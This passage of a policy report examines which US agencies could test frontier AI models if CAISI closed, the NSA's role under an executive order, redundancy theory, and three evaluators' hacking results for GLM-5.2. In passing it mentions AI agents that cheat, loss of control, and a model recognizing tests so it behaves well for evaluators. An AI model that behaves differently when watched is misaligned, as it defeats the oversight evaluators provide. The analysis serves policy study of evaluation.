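Altering some reports would also be risky. UK AISI shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 findings and could object to a false number. Other researchers can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks. Those checks don't exist when CAISI alone tests an unreleased American model with private tasks and sends the results to the White House. The developer might notice an error, but it would have little reason to report one in its favor.

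Staff could also soften a finding before anyone asks them to, especially after seeing a director lose his job in four days. There is no evidence that this has happened at CAISI. It would be very hard to detect, because the first draft would already contain the milder wording.

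## Which other federal agencies could do the work

If CAISI closed tomorrow, the government would still have people who can test a model's hacking ability, but some of the center's other work has no obvious successor. These are the likeliest successors, judging by public evidence:

| Function | Best-placed agency | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | National Security Agency (NSA) | Access for tests of anything except hacking |
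| Hacking | NSA | Results that the public can read |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department | A tester that didn't help build the safeguards |
| Biology and chemistry | Energy or Homeland Security | A known program for testing models |
| Loss of control | None | Nearly everything |
| Standards | NIST's other laboratories | Staff with experience of testing for dangerous abilities |
| Public reports | NIST's other laboratories | Reports on security |

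An agency may also have a good classified program that nobody has described in public.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The Energy Department is the agency best placed to test AI models for nuclear risks because its laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Much of what they know is secret, so a developer can't judge alone whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test its Claude models for these risks. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests.

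The department can evidently do this work with a willing company, but that falls short of a program that tests every leading model. The classifier is a safeguard, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past it. If the department took over from CAISI, it would sometimes judge safeguards it had helped build.

There is less evidence that another agency could take over biology and chemistry testing. IFP expects CAISI to share these tests with the Energy or Homeland Security departments, but it doesn't describe an existing program at either department that could continue them without CAISI. The departments' experts may also have little practice in elicitation, so either department would probably have to hire for it.

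The Energy Department has other advantages. Transformer mentioned its national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there, or to the State Department or the War Department (the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025). Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in Rosen and O'Brien's collection of comments, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, that the Energy laboratories have the expertise and facilities to test AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as the computers that run power grids. But checking whether a useful system is safe to install is a different job from finding out whether a model could help someone poison people.

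### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't reliably stop it. CAISI's work on agents that cheat is relevant to this risk, and there is no public sign that another federal agency has a comparable program.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about getting the most advanced AI models to national security staff quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it also directs agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Checking this requires testing, but the summary doesn't specify who should do it.

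Such a rule also can't cover models the government never adopts. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. Loss of control matters most for these models, because a company may let them write code or run experiments with little supervision.

### NIST's other laboratories

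NIST would still have many people skilled in measurement. Its Information Technology Laboratory has a budget of more than $168 million, going by IFP's remark that $84 million is less than half of it. The laboratory also runs the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes as the latest in a portfolio of evaluations. NIST (2026) announced the program on July 27.

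Outsiders can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, then learns how well the top models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST keeps the data on its own closed system, so developers can't train on the answers.

The program is very small so far. In the road map it published on July 24, NIST (2026) said the program was starting with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, from "a very limited number" of additional tests and models to a large and growing number. The phases have no dates because their timing depends on capacity and on how many people take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, full automation and enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified government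 data.

The program is better than CAISI in one respect, because NIST has said in advance that it will publish a leaderboard listing each eligible model's name, the task, the scores and their uncertainty. CAISI has made no such commitment.

But the program's three starting tasks all involve analyzing images, and developers choose whether to enter. A company has much more reason to enter a genomics test that its model might win than one that could show its model helping to make nerve gas. NIST will also test models first come, first served, which is fair to entrants but doesn't help officials who need results on a particular model within days. The program could take over some of CAISI's general comparisons and its work on methods, but security testing would need different tasks, staff and access.

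### Who else can test hacking

The NSA has an AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone set up when he ran the agency. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* described its aims as understanding threats to AI and helping to make AI more secure for defense contractors and the government's national security systems. Protecting a model from theft and measuring what it could break into are different jobs, but they need many of the same skills. Memorandum 11 adds to the center's protective work by directing it to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI technology, together with the War and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. That help could include joint testing.

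*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, that is, to attack them to find their weaknesses. "Only" is too strong, because CAISI has found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and has published hacking results for several leading models. The NSA does have far more people, with tens of thousands working at its headquarters compound, against perhaps 20 to 35 at CAISI. But its tests are secret, so outsiders have no results by which to judge them.

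The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises utilities, hospitals and banks. It is better placed to use the results of hacking tests than to produce them. It knows which systems attackers target and whom to warn, but in late April 2026 it still didn't have Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model then causing the most alarm in Washington, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA and CAISI both had it.

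So far, the rest of the War Department appears to be mostly a user of AI. Cyber Command, its hacking force, has built systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor, including Chinese open-weight ones. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a draft plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. The executive order President Trump signed a month later doesn't give the Pentagon that job.

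### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Before the president signed the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). The president postponed the signing in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026) and signed the order on June 2.

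*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, highlights two changes from the May draft. The order cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, which gives Commerce a role in a process the draft had left it out of, but only as an adviser.

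The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models. They consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
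2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the War Department. NIST isn't on this list.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
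5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives the NSA's director "such a determination", which read literally means setting the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien interpret this as also including the decision about which models meet the threshold, as does the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In practice the NSA probably does both, because the threshold is secret and only the agency that keeps it can easily apply it.

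The order rules out any mandatory license or approval before release, so companies can decline to hand over a model. But Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". Once a model is on sale, the NSA can test it as any customer could, even without the developer's help.

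The threshold depends on hacking ability alone, which is the main weakness for anyone hoping to replace CAISI. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below it, so steps 4 and 5 would not apply. CAISI's agreements with five developers are broader. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the latest three cover both capabilities and security. It isn't clear that another agency could inherit any of these agreements if CAISI closed.

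Thirty days is also a short time. Theo Bearman, another researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Agencies may also want to use the model during those 30 days to find flaws in their own networks, which would compete with testing for staff and computing. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they might never begin for a model that a company doesn't plan to release.

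The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work of building the benchmarks. NIST may therefore matter more than its place in the order suggests. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

### What the framework says and whether it operates

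Little is publicly known about what the finished framework contains. A White House official said it was complete by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went over it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

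The order says the framework should cover how the government keeps a model confidential and secure, guards against misuse by its own staff, and protects the developer's intellectual property. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the framework may be less of a change than the secrecy suggests.

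Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported in August that the White House had excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing. The exclusion makes practical sense, because anyone can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission. But it means the new process doesn't replace CAISI's most publicly visible work, its assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The NSA could download and test the same models, but the order doesn't instruct it to publish anything about them.

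There is reasonable evidence that the NSA is testing models, but not that it does so through the framework. On August 27 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the NSA's role in the new program as key but noted that Kosiba didn't say which companies were taking part. In September, Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was helping to carry out the order. In December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime".

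VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them or saying what legal power it used. The order gives the government no power to reject a model, so either companies gave way to pressure or officials used other laws, as they had in June.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. IFP says the White House hastily set up a task force in response, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still did not have the model.

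The more serious test came in June, when the government put two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. These controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, and they effectively took the models off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

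The Commerce Department formally made the decision. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, so it was well placed to give its views. But Transformer described a struggle among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence.

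Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, according to Transformer. The list did not include Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, or anyone from the NSA. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms more favorable to industry.

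This account relies on reporters' sources, and a test can influence a decision even if the tester isn't present when it is made. Fall's meetings may also have shaped the security fixes. But officials have published no test results that explain why the models had to be withdrawn from the market or what had improved enough to allow their return. Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The same is true of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, a model the administration first delayed and then approved for release on July 9. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or it may have found less.

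The government had testers in this episode. Two agencies had access to Mythos Preview in April, and one of them tested a later model before the June decision. But the government had no rule for what should happen after a given result, so the people with the most influence decided case by case. Executive Order 14409 provides only part of such a rule. A model that crosses its threshold becomes eligible for voluntary early access, but the order doesn't describe what the government or the developer should do if the tests go badly.

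### Whether the NSA spreads expertise or concentrates it

The NSA's role gives officials inside the government a second source of expertise. If CAISI lost its hacking specialists, the NSA could still test a new model, and it is large enough that a few resignations would not stop it. The two already receive some of the same information. When Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, they told both the NSA and CAISI, according to VandeHei.

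People outside the government get little of this benefit. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody else can catch mistakes. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually argues for less regulation, complained that the public won't learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any outcome. If the NSA's benchmarks had a low token limit, for example, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Had CAISI's GLM-5.2 report had that flaw, an outside researcher could have spotted it, because the report gives its limits. In a classified benchmark, only people with clearances could find the flaw, and they would need a reason to look and the skill to recognize it.

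The NSA also has a conflict of interest in testing models. Its job includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. The agency could therefore be more eager to get the model and keep its abilities secret than to tell the developer how to limit them. There is no evidence that this has distorted a test, and the agency's defensive side has good reasons to want safer models. But the conflict is at least as serious as the one at Commerce, which promotes the industry that CAISI tests.

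Some checks are still possible under secrecy. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA behind closed doors, although the order itself doesn't require the agency to report to them. The Federation of American Scientists suggested bringing in federally funded research centers, which are private or university organizations that work mainly for the government. It named MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure buildings and experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would be well placed to find an error in a benchmark, but less free to criticize it publicly, because they work under contracts with the War Department, which includes the NSA.

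Gathering so much information in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become targets for attackers. This risk would apply to any agency, including CAISI.

The result depends largely on whether CAISI keeps its own hacking tests. While it does, the government has two teams that can disagree about a model, and CAISI has a record of publishing, despite the halt in June. If the work moved entirely to the NSA, the government would again rely on one team. That team would be bigger and probably better at hacking than CAISI's, but companies choosing a model and researchers checking the methods would have no official results to use.

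## Why dependence on one institution is risky, and what a second one adds

A government that relies on one evaluator can suffer from a mistake that nobody else can catch. It can also lose the evaluator through budget cuts, resignations or an order to stop. The institution best placed to catch CAISI's mistakes may not be the one most likely to outlast it. The NSA has its own staff and tasks, so it could find an error in CAISI's work, but the president can stop the work of both. UK AISI is outside the president's authority, but it depends on the same companies as CAISI for access to their models.

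### Landau and Bendor on duplication

Engineers protect a system against a single point of failure by adding a spare, which they call redundancy. The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article begins with an emergency landing of Landau's plane, after which the pilot explained that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Reformers of government, by contrast, wanted organizations with no overlap between units, which work only if every unit is perfectly reliable.

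Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had proved that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. Each spare adds roughly the same cost, but it cuts the chance of total failure by a multiple. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, gives a simple example. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, both fail 1 time in 100. With a third circuit, all three fail 1 time in 1,000.

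A process that needs every step to go right can fail often even when each step rarely does. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, points out that a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 37% of the time. An AI evaluation has fewer steps, but they also all have to go right. If it has eight, from getting the model to delivering the finding, and evaluators get each one right 97% of the time, about 22% of evaluations contain at least one error.

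Landau also valued overlap because it exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches. By its figures, the Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch. With only one supplier, it had no other price to compare, and it did not learn that a launch could cost under $100 million until SpaceX entered the market.

Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) reports that the dominant academic view favors as little redundancy as possible, and cites a government count of 82 federal programs to improve teacher quality. Doran argues that Congress rarely creates such overlap on purpose, and that it grows because each committee protects its own programs. Overlap that grows this way can leave gaps where a backup would matter most. In AI testing, several agencies have a claim to work on hacking, but none outside CAISI has a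 known program on loss of control.

### Flaws that backups share

The political scientist Scott Sagan is the best-known critic of redundancy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One reason is that a single fault can disable every component, as when an infiltrator among the guards helps the attackers.

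Sagan explained this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight (unrealistically high, to make the effect easy to see) and the plane can fly on one working engine, it crashes on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777 instead of three or more.

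An AI evaluator could harm other evaluators in a similar way. If one agency leaked an unreleased model, developers might stop sharing models with any evaluator.

More often, evaluators would make the same mistake. A developer may give both the same version of a model with the same filters still on. They may use the same public benchmarks or set similar token limits. A model that recognizes when it is being tested may behave well for both evaluators. Shared guidance, such as that from the NAAIMES network, makes results easier to compare, but any gap in it affects everyone who follows it.

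### How much a second evaluator helps

Suppose that one evaluator misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Two fully independent evaluators would both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if half of the misses have a common cause, the calculation is:

chance that both miss = 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.10 + 0.01 = 11%

The 10% is the chance that a single problem makes both evaluators fail, and the 1% is the chance that they both fail on the same model for separate reasons. The second evaluator cuts the miss rate by almost half, whereas a fully independent one would cut it to a fifth.

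Adding evaluators also makes false alarms more likely. If two evaluators each have a 5% chance of wrongly calling a harmless model dangerous, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

| Evaluators | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of misses share a cause | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | about 10% |
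| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | about 14% |

Real miss rates for dangerous abilities are unknown, so all of these inputs are illustrative and the pattern matters more than the numbers. A third evaluator with the same blind spots adds almost nothing except false alarms, so a government would gain more by making the second evaluator different from the first.

Whether a second evaluator is worthwhile depends on how many models are dangerous. If 10 in 100 are, a single evaluator misses two of them and raises about 4.5 false alarms. With two evaluators, if half of the misses are shared, the government misses about 1.1 and gets 8.8 false alarms. It therefore catches roughly one more dangerous model but gets about four more false alarms. That is well worth it if a false alarm means a week of extra testing, but much less so if it means taking a useful product off the market.

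Officials also need a rule for when evaluators disagree. If they act only when two independent evaluators both raise an alarm, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25%. But they would then let a dangerous model through 36% of the time, more often than with one evaluator, because a miss by either one is enough. A sensible response to disagreement is to find out why the results differ before choosing between them.

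### Shirking and extra risk

Sagan's other two objections concern people. Unlike spare engines, guards and agencies know about each other, and each may work less hard because it expects the others to catch a problem. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspected that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet switches had apparently been installed upside down. His guess is plausible, but the number of reviewers doesn't prove it.

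A second evaluator could lose much of its value if each one worked less carefully because the other was also looking. If this raised each evaluator's miss rate from 20% to 30%, and half of the misses still had a common cause, both would miss a dangerous ability about 17% of the time. The government would be paying for two evaluators to get a miss rate only slightly below the 20% of one working alone.

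People may also take more risks because they have a backup. Sagan used this idea to explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in its booster rocket. When engineers worried that cold would affect the first, managers reassured themselves that the second would hold, but the cold had stiffened both. Sagan's reading is contested, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blamed NASA's rules and engineering culture. Similarly, an AI developer might shorten its own tests because two governments were going to test the model anyway.

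Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but showed how much it depends on assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's models, each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness, which starts at 75%, by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and effectiveness no longer fell to zero. No public data showed which assumption was right.

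Ghaffarzadegan later used a simulation to try to separate the three effects in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, shared flaws could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the shared flaws worse. Extra risk-taking didn't by itself reverse the gains from adding guards. Because the simulation assumes that Sagan's mechanisms exist, it can show how they might interact but not how strong they are in real organizations.

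Bunn proposed testing guard forces with mock attacks. Governments could test AI evaluators in a similar way by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous ability and recording which ones find it. Repeating the test with different models would show how often two evaluators miss the same ability.

### The coronavirus test of February 2020

In February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent thousands of faulty coronavirus tests to 48 public health laboratories, according to BuzzFeed News. The country had no tests ready to track the outbreak. Dark Daily (2024), which covers the laboratory industry, wrote that the failure delayed the response at a critical time.

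The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, reviewed the failure twice. Two HHS lawyers with science backgrounds interviewed nine CDC employees and contractors for the HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings of the Immediate Office of the General Counsel's Investigation* (2020), which says that public health laboratories could not validate the kits in early February. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (October 2023), found weaknesses in how the CDC developed the kits and in its laboratory quality processes across the agency, and said these "may have contributed" to the failure. The audit recommended written procedures for developing kits and a documented way to secure enough staff and laboratory space in future emergencies. The CDC eventually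 produced a working test.

Dozens of laboratories in the United States tried the kits and found that they didn't work, but the country had no other test to use in the meantime. Having many outsiders who can check an institution's work doesn't provide a substitute for that institution. Similarly, an outside researcher who finds an error in a CAISI report probably can't replace CAISI in testing the next unreleased model.

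The comparison with the CDC is weakest on how failures are detected. A laboratory can try a kit on samples whose correct result it already knows. Nobody knows in advance which dangerous abilities a new AI model has, so an evaluation that missed one looks the same as an evaluation that correctly found none. A failure in AI evaluation could therefore last much longer than the CDC's did. The CDC case also supports improving quality controls, which is cheaper than creating a second institution. The CDC was a large agency with bad quality controls, and better ones might have prevented the failure.

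### NIST, the NSA and a random-number standard

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has itself relied on outside expertise. Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind a secret key may be able to read the messages it protects. In 2006, NIST included a method for generating them, Dual_EC_DRBG, in its recommendations, although cryptographers had raised concerns about its security. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, raised the suspicion that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST advised the public that fall to stop using it, according to a timeline in a talk by one of the agency's cryptographers (Kelsey, 2015).

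NIST then asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for a review. The committee recruited seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They blamed a lack of expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). In its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the committee urged NIST to hire more technical staff and said it could seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted."

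Two agencies had nominally examined the method, but NIST accepted the NSA's judgment, so the second examination added little. NIST noted that a 2002 law made it responsible for these standards and directed it to consult agencies such as the NSA. The duty to consult them did not require NIST to obey them.

This is the closest of the three cases to AI testing, because the same two agencies are involved. If CAISI lost its hacking specialists, nobody there could tell whether the NSA's results were wrong, even though CAISI could still receive and comment on them and an organization chart would still show two evaluators.

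The Dual_EC_DRBG case differs from AI evaluation in two ways. The suspicion there was of deliberate sabotage, and there is no evidence of anything similar in AI evaluations. The method was also public, so outside cryptographers could study it and object before most of the damage was done, although NIST ignored them. If a benchmark is secret and the model is unreleased, outsiders have nothing to study, so the adviser's independence matters even more than it did in 2006.

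### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972 to have its own source of scientific advice. During the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

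Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment had called its reports slow, costly and sometimes biased. But their central argument was that the office duplicated the work of others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the fullest official review of the case. Before the office closed, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recorded the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

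Congress was slow to replace the office. It began asking its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, for technology assessments in fiscal 2002, and the agency had produced 16 by 2019. That is less than one a year, compared with more than 30 documents a year from the old office, although the comparison exaggerates the loss because the old office's 750 documents include workshop proceedings and short memoranda. The audit agency didn't set up a dedicated technology assessment office until 2019, 24 years after the closure, when it planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

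In 1995, other institutions could have done the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) if Congress had directed and paid them to do it. Critics of duplication treated that possibility as existing capacity. If CAISI closed, people could easily make the same mistake about the Energy Department's biologists and chemists. Congress also never repealed the law that established OTA, so the office remained legally authorized for decades with no staff or budget. An attempt to give it $6 million in 2019 failed.

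Yet the Office of Technology Assessment needed much less than an AI evaluator does. It wrote studies and didn't test unreleased products, so a successor could start by hiring analysts and reading the published literature. Lawmakers could also call on the National Academies and universities. CAISI would be harder to replace, because a successor would need to win back companies' trust and rebuild private tests. Congress closed the office deliberately, though, and might well have closed a second one too, so duplication protects much better against accidents than against a government that no longer wants the work done.

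### The case for one institution

A second federal evaluator would compete with CAISI for the few people who can test frontier models well. Bunn cited evidence of a similar problem at some nuclear plants after 2001, when many sites tried to hire guards at once. Background checks became less thorough, hiring standards fell and training got shorter. AI evaluators need years of training, so a shortage of them would last longer.

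Experts are also more useful together. A biologist who knows which answers are dangerous needs an engineer who can get the model to give them, and both need someone to check the statistics. In a larger team, people can review each other's work and cover for a colleague who leaves. One of Bunn's curves describes such a critical mass. A lone guard is only 10% effective, but each guard becomes more effective as the force grows, and nine together are almost certain to succeed. Bunn invented the numbers to show what was possible, but the curve reasonably describes work that one person can't do alone.

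Companies also have good reasons to prefer a single government contact. Each evaluator needs its own access and someone at the company to answer questions, usually in the busy weeks before a release. Two agencies may also make incompatible requests or give contradictory advice. When testing is voluntary, a company that finds the process too burdensome can leave, so adding a second evaluator could reduce the government's total access.

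A second institution also adds a security risk, because each additional institution that holds an unreleased model or dangerous test results gives thieves another target. If each institution had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak between two of them would be about 4%. A good second evaluator can catch an ability that the first one missed, but it can't undo a leak.

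A single institution is also easier to hold responsible. Its staff know that nobody else will catch their errors. If they miss a danger, Congress knows whom to question, whereas two agencies can each say they were relying on the other.

These arguments make a strong case for building one good center before building two. They are strongest while the first is still small. Once it has enough people to cover each subject and review its own work, each extra hire adds less, and a second team starts to look more useful. The arguments also apply only to the quality of testing while the center is working, not to what happens if its director is fired, its reports are blocked or its budget disappears. The larger the center's share of the country's expertise, the more the government loses in those cases.

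### When splitting a team makes both halves worse

Splitting the existing evaluator in two, rather than adding a second one, can reduce the number of people who test models. Suppose a center has 24 people, close to the low end of the estimates for CAISI, and needs six of them to run the computers, handle security and deal with companies, however many tests it runs. The other 18 can test models, with six people on each of three subjects. If the government splits the center into two teams of 12, each team still needs six people for support, which leaves six testers, or two per subject. The total number of testers falls from 18 to 12, and a team can lose half of its knowledge of a subject when one person resigns.

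The earlier model gives a rough test of whether splitting the team is worthwhile. If the undivided team misses 20% of dangerous abilities and half of all misses have a cause common to both halves, the two halves together do better only if each misses less than about 34%. If 80% of misses have a common cause, the limit falls to about 25%, so even a small loss of skill makes the split a mistake. Two halves of one team are likely to be closer to the 80% case, at least at first, because they would start with the same habits, software and test tasks.

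Funding a second institution with new money avoids dividing the existing staff, but it doesn't solve the shortage of experts. By IFP's formula, another team of about 22 people would cost an additional $10 million a year. If the second institution hired most of them from CAISI, the government would be spending more mainly to divide the same experts between two institutions.

Dividing the work by subject doesn't provide redundancy either. If one agency tests hacking, another biology and a third loss of control, the government has three evaluators but only one for each danger. Suppose each agency has an independent 10% chance of being unable to work in a given year. The chance that at least one danger goes untested is then about 27%, compared with 10% for a single center with the same risk. But the chance that all three go untested is only 0.1%, instead of 10%.

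## What several evaluators found when they tested the same models

Three evaluators tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. CAISI and UK AISI published their results in July 2026. Irregular, a security company that also evaluates models for OpenAI, published its results in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026).

The three tests are a natural experiment in what extra evaluators add. But the evaluators used different tasks, settings and budgets, so a difference between two results rarely has one clear cause.

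### Three evaluators, one model

| Evaluator | Tasks | Limits | Models closest to GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, 285 hacking puzzles | 300 messages per Chrome task, 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| UK AISI, short tasks | 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty | 5 attempts of 2.5 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |
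| UK AISI, long attack | The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps | 10 runs of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Irregular | Short tasks, multi-stage attacks, open-ended research on real software | Not stated | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable |

The token limits are hard to compare because CAISI counts weighted tokens, and a million of those can cover roughly 20 million unweighted tokens. If UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million is unweighted, CAISI may have allowed more tokens on short tasks.

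The evaluators largely agreed on those tasks. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI reached the same conclusion using different tasks, and the match held at all four levels of difficulty. This makes it less likely that CAISI's result was a quirk of its benchmarks.

The result was different on the long attack, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. UK AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with the lag of six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models in 2025.

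CAISI couldn't have found this weakness with the tests it published, because each of its tasks ends with a single puzzle or a single piece of attack software. Someone who read only CAISI's report could reasonably have concluded that GLM-5.2 was as dangerous as Opus 4.6 when used for hacking. UK AISI's result suggests that GLM-5.2 is less dangerous when working alone, but it could still be about as useful as Opus 4.6 to a skilled attacker who can take over when it gets stuck.

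UK AISI called the comparison on long attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks for testing them than it has short tasks. When a model stalls during a long attack, the test also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan.

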